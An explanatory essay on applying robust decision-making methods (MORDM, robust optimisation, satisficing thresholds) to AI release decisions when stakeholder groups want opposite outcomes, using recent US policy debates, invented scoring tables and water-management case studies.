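# Robust choices about AI when stakeholders rank the outcomes in opposite ways

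## The problem: uncertain AI futures and groups that want opposite things

A company that has trained a powerful AI model must decide how widely to release it. It can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. It can keep the weights private and let the public use the model through its own service, with filters and monitoring. It can limit access to organisations it has vetted, or it can keep the model in-house. Governments face the same decision indirectly when they write rules on what companies may do.

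Nobody knows what will follow from an AI release, and the people it affects want different outcomes. Decision analysts have worked on choices with both features for decades, mostly in water supply and climate policy. One of their main tools is robust decision making (RDM), which tests options against many futures to find where each fails, without requiring people to agree on probabilities first. Researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it. Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) combines RDM with a computer search that keeps several goals separate. It is less clear whether such methods can help when the outcome one group hopes for is the one another group most wants to prevent, as is often the case in decisions about AI.

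Whether to publish a model's weights is the hardest release decision because it can't be undone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also describes the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims. Users can run a model on their own premises when their data must stay there, and they can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. Openness also spreads power over the technology beyond a few firms and countries.

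The same openness lets a user remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, without the developer being able to see it. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, since the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one way to judge a release, by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing models, though small additions can still add up. These points don't settle what a developer should do with a particular model, and Tse and colleagues don't claim that they do.

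### How far apart people are

In September 2026, American politicians offered two very different answers to advanced AI. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to the press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, including any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill has not become law.

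On the 29th, President Donald Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing" and that Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. The signatories also agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump then ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The administration now uses the term for an industry it wants to grow, while two members of Congress want to make building superintelligence a crime.

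The camps are less clearly divided than the two documents suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have themselves called for a slowdown, which Trump resists because he fears China would pull ahead.

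The companies have split differently over open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open-weight models. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as absent, though OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records widely circulated proposals from opponents to prohibit publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful systems.

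The companies disagree less with each other. Anthropic did not sign in July, but both it and Nvidia opposed blanket bans that month, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which models to open and on what conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) starts from the same question and proposes release tiers that depend on demonstrated safety.

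Many surveys about AI measure what people expect rather than what they want. The best-known gap between experts and the public is a gap in expectations. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on answers from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to improve how people do their jobs, but those figures come from Pew, so they are not independent evidence. The two groups gave similar answers when Pew asked what they wanted. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI enters their lives (55% of the public, 57% of the experts), and majorities of both worried more about too little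 regulation than too much.

Groups do express opposed wishes on narrower questions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025 whether companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Still, majorities of both groups were against, and the percentages are rough because the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and social media.

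*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public whether they agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that feels something. On a scale where zero was neutral, researchers disagreed on average (−0.70) and the public slightly agreed (0.20). The standard deviations, 1.20 and 1.39, were larger than the gap between the averages, so many people in each group held the other group's view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 professionals and found little consensus, within or between professional groups, on when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

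Most Americans stand somewhere between a ban and full speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. "Too quickly" was the majority answer in both parties, chosen by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another poll that month, in which respondents wanted to slow development but not stop it. Complete opposition, in which one group's best outcome is another's worst, is therefore the extreme case, but it still matters because legislators and governments are acting on positions close to it.

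### The terms of the problem

An option is a course of action open to the decision maker; the literature also calls it a policy or a strategy. A future is one fully specified way the world could turn out, which an analyst uses to test an option. An objective is something a group wants more of or less of, such as the number of researchers who can study a model or the damage from cyberattacks. A stakeholder group is a set of people with a stake in the decision whom the analyst treats as sharing one set of preferences. Treating them this way is a considerable simplification, as the 111 professionals show.

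Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. A company releasing a model more capable than any before it has no long record of that model from which to estimate the odds, as an insurer has for house fires, and its critics may reject whatever odds it names.

Normative uncertainty is disagreement or doubt about what should be valued and how to judge trade-offs. In *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), who work on climate policy, argue for modelling it separately from uncertainty about the future. A plan that holds up across every future an analyst can think of may still be unjust, and a fair plan may fail as soon as something unexpected happens. Separating the uncertainties also helps to show whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or for an argument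 about ethics, which matters a great deal for AI. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues warn that when both uncertainties are present, even the meaning of "success" can become ambiguous.

RDM analysts usually begin by sorting a problem into four parts. The letters come from the RAND researchers who devised the scheme:

- *Uncertainties (X)* are the things the decision maker does not control. For a model release they include how fast attackers learn to misuse the model, how fast defenders patch their systems, and whether a competitor publishes something equally capable.
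- *Levers (L)* are the things the decision maker does control: whether to publish the weights, whom to admit, which safeguards to attach. One setting of all the levers is an option.
- *Relations (R)* connect the levers and uncertainties to results. In water planning this is typically a simulation of rivers, reservoirs and demand.
- *Measures (M)* are the results that people care about, each with a way to score it.

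In symbols, M = R(L, X). For a given option L, the analyst uses the relations R to calculate the measures M in each of many futures X, often thousands. X and R are the sources of deep uncertainty, since the parties may disagree about both the range of futures and the model of how the world responds.

Normative uncertainty enters through M, the measures. Choosing measures is already a value judgement, and a measure can't be used to rank options until somebody has said whether more of it is better. People rarely disagree about this for a reservoir, since almost everyone wants to avoid water shortages, but for AI it can be the whole dispute.

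### Three kinds of conflict

People with different priorities care about the same objectives and want each to move in the same direction, but they weigh them differently. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the September poll, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Many respondents clearly want both. Two people who differ only in how much of one goal they would give up for the other may both welcome a new option that does well on both, so such an option is worth looking for.

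Two groups have opposite rankings when one orders the options in exactly the reverse of the other's order. This can happen even when they share every objective. Suppose both groups value research and security, and each step towards openness adds some research but reduces security. If one group cares mostly about research and the other mostly about security, the first will welcome every step and the second will resist it. Groups can also reach opposite rankings because they disagree about what a release would do.

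The deepest conflict arises when the same outcome counts as success for one group and failure for another. For example, Tse and colleagues list the spread of influence over AI beyond a few laboratories as a benefit of open weights, and the spread of models beyond any central point of accountability as a risk, though the two are nearly the same fact. Superintelligence is a clearer case, because a working system would be a triumph for those trying to build it and the very thing Sanders and Casar want to prohibit. If one group wants a quantity *f* to be as large as possible and the other wants it as small as possible, any change in *f* that helps one group hurts the other, so designing better options cannot help both unless they also care about something else.

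### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has four options for a new model. *Open release* means publishing the weights. *Safeguarded release* means letting anyone use the model through the developer's service, with filters and monitoring. *Restricted release* means giving access only to vetted organisations, and *holding back* means keeping the model inside the company.

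The developer considers three futures: one where misuse outpaces defence, one where defence keeps pace, and one where a rival releases an equally capable model whatever the developer does.

Two stakeholder groups score every option in every future from 0 to 100, with higher scores for results they prefer. The access group wants as many people as possible to have the model, while the caution group wants as few people as possible to have a capability that nobody can take back.

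| Group | Option | Misuse outpaces defence | Defence keeps pace | Rival releases an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open release | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| Access | Safeguarded release | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Access | Restricted release | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Access | Holding back | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Caution | Open release | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Caution | Safeguarded release | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Caution | Restricted release | 65 | 75 | 60 |
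| Caution | Holding back | 90 | 85 | 65 |

In every column, the access group ranks the options in the order open, safeguarded, restricted, holding back, and the caution group ranks them in reverse. So even a perfect forecast would not end their disagreement. If both groups learned that defence will keep pace with misuse, each would still rank first the option that the other ranks last.

The scores contain more information than the rankings. The access group's best and worst options are 80 points apart in all three futures. For the caution group, the gap is 85 points when misuse outpaces defence, 55 when defence keeps pace and 45 when a rival releases an equal model. The last figure reflects marginal risk, since holding this model back prevents less harm once an equal one has been released. In that future, the caution group loses only 5 points by moving from holding back to restricted release.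 Any method must use differences like these to do better than choosing at random.

Each group scored the outcomes by its own standards, so a 70 from the access group may not equal a 70 from the caution group. Adding the two groups' scores would require a further judgement about how they compare, which the table does not contain. A full analysis would also replace each group's single score with several objectives. The groups' rankings are exact opposites, which is a harsher disagreement than most of the polling would justify, but this makes the test demanding because the groups cannot share a favourite.

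People who study such problems would handle this table in four ways. Analysts in the MORDM tradition would keep the two groups' scores separate, show what each group would give up under each option, and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it. Others would ask each group for the lowest result it could accept and search for an option that meets both minimums. Advocates of deliberation would bring the groups together to argue, because they think preferences can change once people hear each other's reasons. Still others think that some values must lose in a conflict like this one, and that the decision maker should combine the preferences by an openly stated rule and admit whose values lost.

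## Keep the objectives separate: many-objective robust decision making

The usual way to compare options that serve several goals is to give each goal a weight and recommend the option with the highest weighted total score. The analysts who developed many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) object mainly that somebody must set the weights before anybody has seen what the options can achieve. The recommendation then depends on that person's values without showing them.

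In the worked example, any of the options can score best, depending on how the two groups' scores are weighted. Suppose for the moment that a point means the same to both groups, and consider the future in which defence keeps pace with misuse. If the access group's score has weight *w* and the caution group's score has weight 1 − *w*, holding back scores best when *w* is below 2/9, restricted release between 2/9 and 1/3, safeguarded release between 1/3 and 2/3, and open release above 2/3. An analyst who reports only that safeguarded release scored best has decided how much each group counts without disclosing that decision to readers.

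Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues (2013), in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, introduced the alternative of mapping the trade-offs first and choosing afterwards. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, explain that people often start planning with little idea of how their goals interact or what range of results is possible, so any weights they give at that stage are partly guesses. Once they have seen the trade-offs, they can choose "what they prefer with the knowledge of what is possible". Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front*, cite psychological research that gives this some support, suggesting that people often work out their preferences at the moment of choosing and that those preferences shift with the context.

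Plotting trade-offs can also show that a conflict is smaller than people thought. Singh and colleagues describe a marine planning study that plotted offshore wind, commercial fishing and whale watching against one another. Considering the three together avoided more than $1 million in losses, added over $10 billion in value, and prevented disputes over trade-offs that turned out to be weak.

*Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives* (2015), a study of water planning in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas, reports another problem with lumping goals together. When planners merge many concerns into a few measures, some of the concerns determine the design in ways nobody can predict. The paper also makes a much larger claim, that keeping objectives separate is a way to battle Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences.

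### From framing to choice

Analysts usually try out these methods on an imaginary lake. A town earns money from activities that release phosphorus into the water. The lake can clear a certain amount, but past a tipping point it becomes eutrophic, meaning overloaded with nutrients, and it won't recover unless people actively remove the pollution. One equation describes the phosphorus level *X* from year to year:

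X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + Y(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b·X(t)

Here *a* is the town's pollution, *Y* is natural inflow, and *b* is the share of phosphorus the lake loses each year. The fraction stands for phosphorus the sediment returns to the water. It stays small while the lake is clean and rises steeply as *X* grows, which creates the tipping point.

MORDM begins with framing, in which analysts and stakeholders fill in the four parts of the RAND scheme. In the version that Singh and colleagues studied, the only lever was how much pollution to allow, which the town could change every five years for a century. They used five measures: overall economic benefit, average phosphorus, the benefit to people alive now, the benefit to later generations, and how reliably the lake stays below its tipping point.

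The second step is a computer search for good options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about those objectives has a reason to pick a dominated option, so an analyst can drop it without taking sides. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto set. The computer searches for them with a method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a batch of random options, simulates their results, favours the options that no other dominates, and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering the survivors. Older methods ran a separate optimisation for every set of weights, which becomes impractical with three or more objectives.

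This search produced 399 strategies for the lake. The one with the cleanest water achieved only 5% of the possible range on economic benefit. A strategy that favoured the economy reached 93% on benefit but only 12% on phosphorus, and a compromise scored around 60% on both. Singh and colleagues also optimised a plan for money alone, assuming perfect foresight. Its reliability fell to 11% once natural pollution varied.

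These results depend on one set of baseline assumptions, so the third step is to test the strategies in many other futures. Singh and colleagues used 90,000, generated from nine different assumptions about natural pollution. They measured a strategy's robustness, or how well it holds up across the futures, as the share in which it met minimum standards for economic activity, phosphorus and reliability all at once. The economic strategy had met the standards in every baseline future, but the lake collapsed under it in a third of the wider set. The compromise strategy met them in almost every future, and the lake collapsed in 2 of the 90,000. Strategies with results close to the compromise were much less robust, so an analyst can't assume they are interchangeable with it.

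Scenario discovery, the fourth step, is a statistical search for the conditions under which an option fails. Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026), in *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty*, applied it to a hypothetical case based on Australia's plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. They looked for staffing plans that would keep many vessels available without paying for surplus crew. They tested 28 plans in 20,000 futures and counted an average of fewer than five available vessels as a failure. An algorithm then searched for a simple range of conditions that contained many failures and few successes. The range it found involved three rates at which officers in the two lowest ranks leave the navy. It contained 62% of all failures, and 65% of the cases inside it were failures.

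A navy could use a finding like this to decide what to monitor, and perhaps to raise junior officers' pay. The same analysis suggested that late deliveries would hardly affect how many vessels were available. But the model limited each delivery's delay to half a year, so it didn't test the effect of a delay of several years.

The method offers the least help with the final step, when somebody has to choose a strategy. Singh and colleagues had no real stakeholders, so they picked the compromise themselves, taking the strategy whose worst score across the objectives was highest. They call this rule ad hoc and doubt its assumption that everyone would sacrifice equally on every goal. They also knew of no formal study of how people respond to trade-off displays like theirs. Osika and colleagues warn that even three or four objectives can overwhelm a decision maker, and they found no standard procedure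 for getting from the Pareto set to a final choice.

Decision makers can also steer the search as it runs, looking at one part of the Pareto set at a time. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2025), in *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty*, propose this to reduce decision makers' mental load, but so far they have demonstrated it only on a hypothetical water problem.

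### Searching for robustness directly

The original MORDM searches for strategies under a single reference future, so it can miss good options. A strategy that is slightly worse than the best in that future, but does well in most others, may be left off the list that analysts test. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, reduce this risk by repeating the search in several futures, an approach other researchers had introduced as multi-scenario MORDM. To choose the futures, they keep those in which every outcome falls in the worse half of its range, then pick the few that differ most from one another.

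Many-objective robust optimisation (MORO) goes further by measuring robustness during the search. It runs every candidate through a sample of futures, scores the candidate's robustness on each objective, and searches for the best trade-offs among those scores.

*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compared the three methods on a lake problem with four objectives. Multi-scenario MORDM searched for strategies in the reference future and four difficult ones, while MORO used a sample of 50. The researchers then tested every resulting strategy in the same 10,000 futures, pooled the strategies from all three methods, and removed any that another dominated on robustness. They did this for three kinds of pollution policy. The table shows how many strategies from each method remained.

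| Pollution policy | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | MORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule fixed in advance | 1 of 90 | 25 of 291 | 7 of 7 |
| Rule that resets pollution every ten years | 2 of 48 | 26 of 113 | 6 of 6 |
| Rule that resets pollution every year | 6 of 110 | 58 of 209 | 22 of 22 |

Every MORO strategy survived, and very few from ordinary MORDM did. But MORO needs far more computing. For the fixed schedule, one MORO search took 15 million runs of the lake model, compared with 2.5 million for multi-scenario MORDM and 500,000 for ordinary MORDM. MORO strategies also usually did worse in any one future than strategies tuned to that future, a loss researchers call the price of robustness.

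Turan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the submarine case. They called a staffing plan robust if it kept at least five vessels available in 80% of the 20,000 futures. Only 6 of the 28 MORDM plans met this standard, while all 29 MORO plans did, even though the MORO search had used only 25 futures. The MORO search took about 225 hours of processor time, compared with 24 for MORDM.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend multi-scenario MORDM for most problems because it gains much of the robustness with a moderate amount of computation. They would choose MORO only for a fixed plan where robustness is clearly the priority. Publishing a model's weights is close to that case, since the developer can't revise the decision as it learns more. A service that the developer can tighten or withdraw is more like the lake study's rules that adjust pollution releases every few years. Those rules made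 the strategies from all three methods more robust.

The comparisons show which search method finds more robust options, but not whether opposed groups would accept them, because the lake town is imaginary and a single navy wants both available submarines and low costs.

### How a framing can favour one side

An analysis without weights is still not neutral, because the analysts have to choose how to measure each goal. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) tested how much that choice matters on the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Fuller reservoirs produce more power but leave less room to catch a flood.

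The researchers framed the problem in four ways and ran a separate search for each:

- *Worst case.* The search judged each policy for running the reservoirs by its worst result across 50 simulated periods of 20 years. For floods, that meant the highest average damage in any period, with a penalty that climbed very steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres.
- *Worst first percentile.* The search used 1,000 simulated years and looked at the results that only one year in a hundred would exceed. It treated the highest flood level and the time the river takes to fall again as separate objectives.
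- *Expected value.* The search used average results for everything except the highest flood level, which it treated as in the previous framing.
- *Expected value with stable power.* This added a further objective, to keep electricity production steady from year to year.

Quinn and colleagues then tested every policy on 100 times as many simulated river flows as they had used in the search. They also scored the policies from each framing by the measures of the other three framings.

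Several policies produced by the worst-case framing would have let a once-in-a-century flood over Hanoi's dikes, although the framing was meant to be extremely cautious about floods. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, and the national flood committee had suggested the damage formula. The framing's policies did well on electricity by every framing's measure. One reason for the poor flood protection was that damage was averaged over 20-year periods, so one disastrous flood among many dry years could give the same average as frequent small floods. The steep penalty also made the worst case very sensitive to which floods were in the sample, so the search did not reliably separate safer policies from riskier ones.

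The worst-first-percentile framing used a much gentler penalty and protected the city better, with some loss of electricity. Nobody had intended to favour power companies over the residents of Hanoi. The stakeholders could have studied the worst-case trade-offs carefully and picked a compromise that looked sensible without learning that the whole set favoured electricity.

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model could easily make the same mistake by measuring misuse by its average yearly damage. The average could hide one catastrophe among many quiet years, and that catastrophe may be the caution group's whole reason for objecting. Running rival framings is a good way to catch this, but it takes a lot of computing (1.7 million hours for the three newer Red River framings) and works only if somebody thinks of the right one.

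### When the groups rank the options in reverse

MORDM relies on the Pareto filter to shorten the list before anyone has to argue about values. How much it shortens the list depends on how far the objectives conflict. Suppose there are *n* options and *m* objectives, the scores on different objectives are unrelated, and no two options tie. The expected size of the Pareto set is then

E(n, m) = the sum, for k from 1 to n, of E(k, m − 1) / k, with E(n, 1) = 1.

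This follows from ranking the options from best to worst on one objective. Only options ranked above the *k*th can dominate it, so the *k*th option is undominated if it belongs to the Pareto set of the first *k* options on the other *m* − 1 objectives. That set has E(k, m − 1) members on average, and each of the *k* options is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance that the *k*th option is undominated is E(k, m − 1) / k. Adding up these chances for all the options gives the formula.

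With 1,000 options and a single objective, one option survives. The expected number rises to about 7.5 with two unrelated objectives, 29 with three, 76 with four and 157 with five. This fits Osika and colleagues' remark that a problem with five objectives can leave hundreds of solutions. So each extra objective lengthens the decision maker's list, even when nobody's goals are opposed.

Exact opposition is much worse. If two groups rank 1,000 options in opposite orders, all 1,000 survive the Pareto filter, because the groups disagree about every pair and so no option dominates another. The same thing happens with the four options in the worked example. Moving from open to safeguarded release lowers the access group's score by 10 to 20 points, depending on the future, and raises the caution group's by 25 to 30. Every other move also helps one group and hurts the other, so the filter removes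 none of the four options.

Suppose the groups agree to change course only if nobody objects, which is the most natural rule for people who refuse to be overridden. If the developer is holding the model back, the access group would welcome any of the other three options, but the caution group will veto them all. If the developer already plans an open release, the access group will veto the alternatives. If the default is a restricted release, each group will block the change the other wants. The default always stands, so whoever sets it has in effect made the decision.

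For AI, the law often sets the default. Where no law restricts release, the developer can choose any of the four options, and the caution group cannot veto that choice. Under the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, developers would instead have to win consent. The defaults also differ in how reversible they are, since the groups can later agree to end a policy of holding back but cannot undo an open release.

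Defenders of MORDM can fairly answer that they meant it to inform whoever makes the decision and never proposed a unanimity rule. In this example, though, that person still has to resolve the entire dispute. Going further requires a rule for comparing the groups, and any such rule brings back the judgements that the method was meant to postpone.

The rule that Singh and colleagues used for their compromise is an example. For the four options, it selects restricted release, whose lowest score for either group in any future is 40. Halving all the access group's scores changes only the units, not what the group prefers, but the rule then selects safeguarded release. It treats a point from one group as equal to a point from the other, which is as much a value judgement as any weight.

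Interests also conflict in the water problems for which analysts built these methods. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi city robustness conflicts* (2017) studies Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill in North Carolina. Their water utilities all want to avoid shortages and financial trouble, but making one utility's plan as robust as possible can badly weaken the others' plans. An option can therefore perform well across thousands of futures for one group and fail for another, so an analyst has to report robustness separately for each group.

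### Changing the options

The best reply to all this is that the options can change. When people dislike the trade-offs, MORDM lets them return to the framing step and add levers. Two groups that rank the current options in opposite orders may agree on a new one. This is possible whenever each group cares about something that the other can give up with little loss.

Suppose someone proposes a fifth option in the worked example, *safeguarded release with funded defences*. The developer releases the model with the same safeguards and also pays for work that makes misuse less harmful, such as helping hospitals and power companies secure their computers. It charges users slightly more to cover the cost. The table compares this option with its two closest alternatives.

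| Group | Option | Misuse outpaces defence | Defence keeps pace | Rival releases an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Safeguarded release | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Access | Safeguarded release with funded defences | 68 | 78 | 73 |
| Access | Restricted release | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Caution | Safeguarded release | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Caution | Safeguarded release with funded defences | 50 | 70 | 62 |
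| Caution | Restricted release | 65 | 75 | 60 |

Under the package, the access group scores 2 points lower in every future than under plain safeguarded release, and the caution group scores 10 to 20 points higher. The two groups' rankings are no longer exact opposites. If a rival releases an equal model, both groups prefer the package to restricted release, because stronger defences protect people from the rival's model too.

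The package still doesn't dominate any of the original options across all three futures. The access group would veto a move to it from plain safeguarded release, though over a loss of only 2 points. A small addition, perhaps cheaper use of the model for university researchers, could win the group over. If the addition raised the access group's score by more than 2 points and lowered the caution group's by less than 10, both groups would prefer the enlarged package to plain safeguarded release in every future, and nobody would need to compare one group's points with the other's.

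Other defaults are harder to change. If the developer is holding the model back, the caution group loses 40 points under the package as first proposed when misuse outpaces defence, and 15 when defence keeps pace. If the default is open release, the access group loses between 12 and 22 points. New packages therefore help most when the default is between withholding the model and releasing it openly.

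Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a similar argument about advanced AI in general. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if nearly everyone, despite having very different concerns, would find it much better than the present. His argument depends on how much AI could enlarge the world's resources. Suppose two rivals each hold half of everything and value every doubling of their own resources about equally. A rival that seized the other's half would gain one doubling. If AI multiplied the total a thousandfold and the rivals kept equal shares, each would gain about ten doublings. Fighting over the shares could then gain either rival only one more doubling, and it would put the other ten at risk.

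This is a good reason for rivals to look for joint gains before they fight, but it applies only to people who want more of something that can grow. It doesn't help two countries that each want to be the most powerful, or people who want superintelligence never to exist. Rivals must also believe that the growth will come and that they will keep their share, which many people who want to slow AI down doubt.

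In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are less hopeful about agreement. They start from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best ones. They doubt that everyone will come to share the right values. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, which could let even a minority that cares about doing good bargain for much of what it wants. Two groups with different values can both gain from such a trade if each gives up what it cares about less.

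Moorhouse and MacAskill see threats as a serious weakness in this plan. Someone who knows what another group most wants to prevent can threaten to do it unless paid, and such extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade. Suppose a developer always intended to release a model with safeguards. It might accept money from the caution group for better defences, and both could benefit. But it could instead announce an open release it never wanted, so that the caution group would pay it to stop. The two deals might have identical terms, but the second would leave the caution group worse off than if nobody had been able to bargain.

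## Find what every group can accept: satisficing thresholds

Two groups that will never agree on a favourite may still both accept the same option. To look for one, an analyst can ask each group for its satisficing threshold, the lowest result it accepts as good enough, and then prefer the option that meets every threshold in the most futures. Researchers call this robust satisficing.

Let v_g(o, s) stand for group *g*'s score for option *o* in future *s*, t_g for that group's threshold, and N for the number of futures. The share of futures in which the option passes is

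R(o) = (number of futures s in which v_g(o, s) ≥ t_g for every group g) / N

An option with R(o) = 1 is acceptable to everybody in every future the analyst tested. Singh and colleagues scored their lake strategies in much the same way.

The main advantage for opposed groups is that the calculation compares each group's scores only with that group's own threshold, never with the other group's scores. If the access group halved all its scores and its threshold, every option would pass in the same futures as before. By contrast, halving one group's scores changed which option the lake study's worst-score rule chose.

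Thresholds also suit people who know what they need. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) recommends them where a plan has to satisfy a hard constraint, such as a city's demand for water or a fixed budget. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) describes neighbouring water utilities that wanted reliability above 99%, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20% of years, and a limit on worst-case losses. Of the robustness measures it compared, only the one that combined all three requirements chose a plan that met them. That is partly true by construction, but it means the other measures chose plans that fell short of what the utilities had asked for.

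"Satisficing" has two better-known meanings. Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and information, used it for a search rule in which a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and stops at the first that reaches it. The philosopher Michael Slote used it for the claim that a person may rightly choose a good enough outcome even when a better one requires no extra sacrifice, as when a homeowner accepts a generous offer knowing that a higher one is available.

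*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) distinguishes robust satisficing from the satisficing of Simon and Slote. Simon's reasons for stopping a search early don't justify robust satisficing when an analyst compares options side by side, because there is no search to cut short. The rule also doesn't need Slote's claim that it can be rational to choose a good-enough option over a better one. Passing the thresholds can be necessary for choosing an option without being sufficient, and decision makers can then discard dominated options or choose on other grounds.

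### Thresholds in the worked example

The table shows the number of futures, out of three, in which each release option meets both groups' thresholds. It includes the package from the previous section, which combines a safeguarded release with developer funding for defences.

| Access threshold | Caution threshold | Open | Safeguarded | Safeguarded with funded defences | Restricted | Holding back |
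|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we leave the package aside for now and set both thresholds at 40, restricted release passes in every future. Safeguarded release passes in two but fails when misuse outpaces defence, because it then gives the caution group only 30. So two groups with exactly opposite rankings can still agree on an option, provided each can accept a 40.

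A small change in one threshold reverses this choice, even though the options, the futures and both groups' rankings stay the same. If the access group asks for 50 and the caution group stays at 40, restricted release passes only when defence keeps pace, while safeguarded release still passes in two futures. With both thresholds at 70, none of the four original options passes in any future.

The package does much better. With both thresholds at 50, it is the only option that passes in all three futures, and even at 70 it passes when defence keeps pace. Water planners have seen similar gains from combining measures. The utilities Reed and Herman describe could not reach their required performance by restricting water use alone, and also had to transfer water to one another and set up financial protection, such as insurance. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi city robustness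 conflicts* found that combining water transfers, financial tools and coordinated limits on demand made the region more robust and reduced the conflicts between its cities. When no option passes, the first response should be to look for new ones before pressing anyone to accept less.

At thresholds of 40, the package and restricted release both pass in every scenario, so R(o) does not distinguish between them. The two groups still disagree about which to choose. Compared with restricted release, the package would gain the access group 23 to 33 points. The caution group would lose 15 points if misuse outpaces defence and 5 if defence keeps pace, but would gain 2 if a rival releases an equal model.

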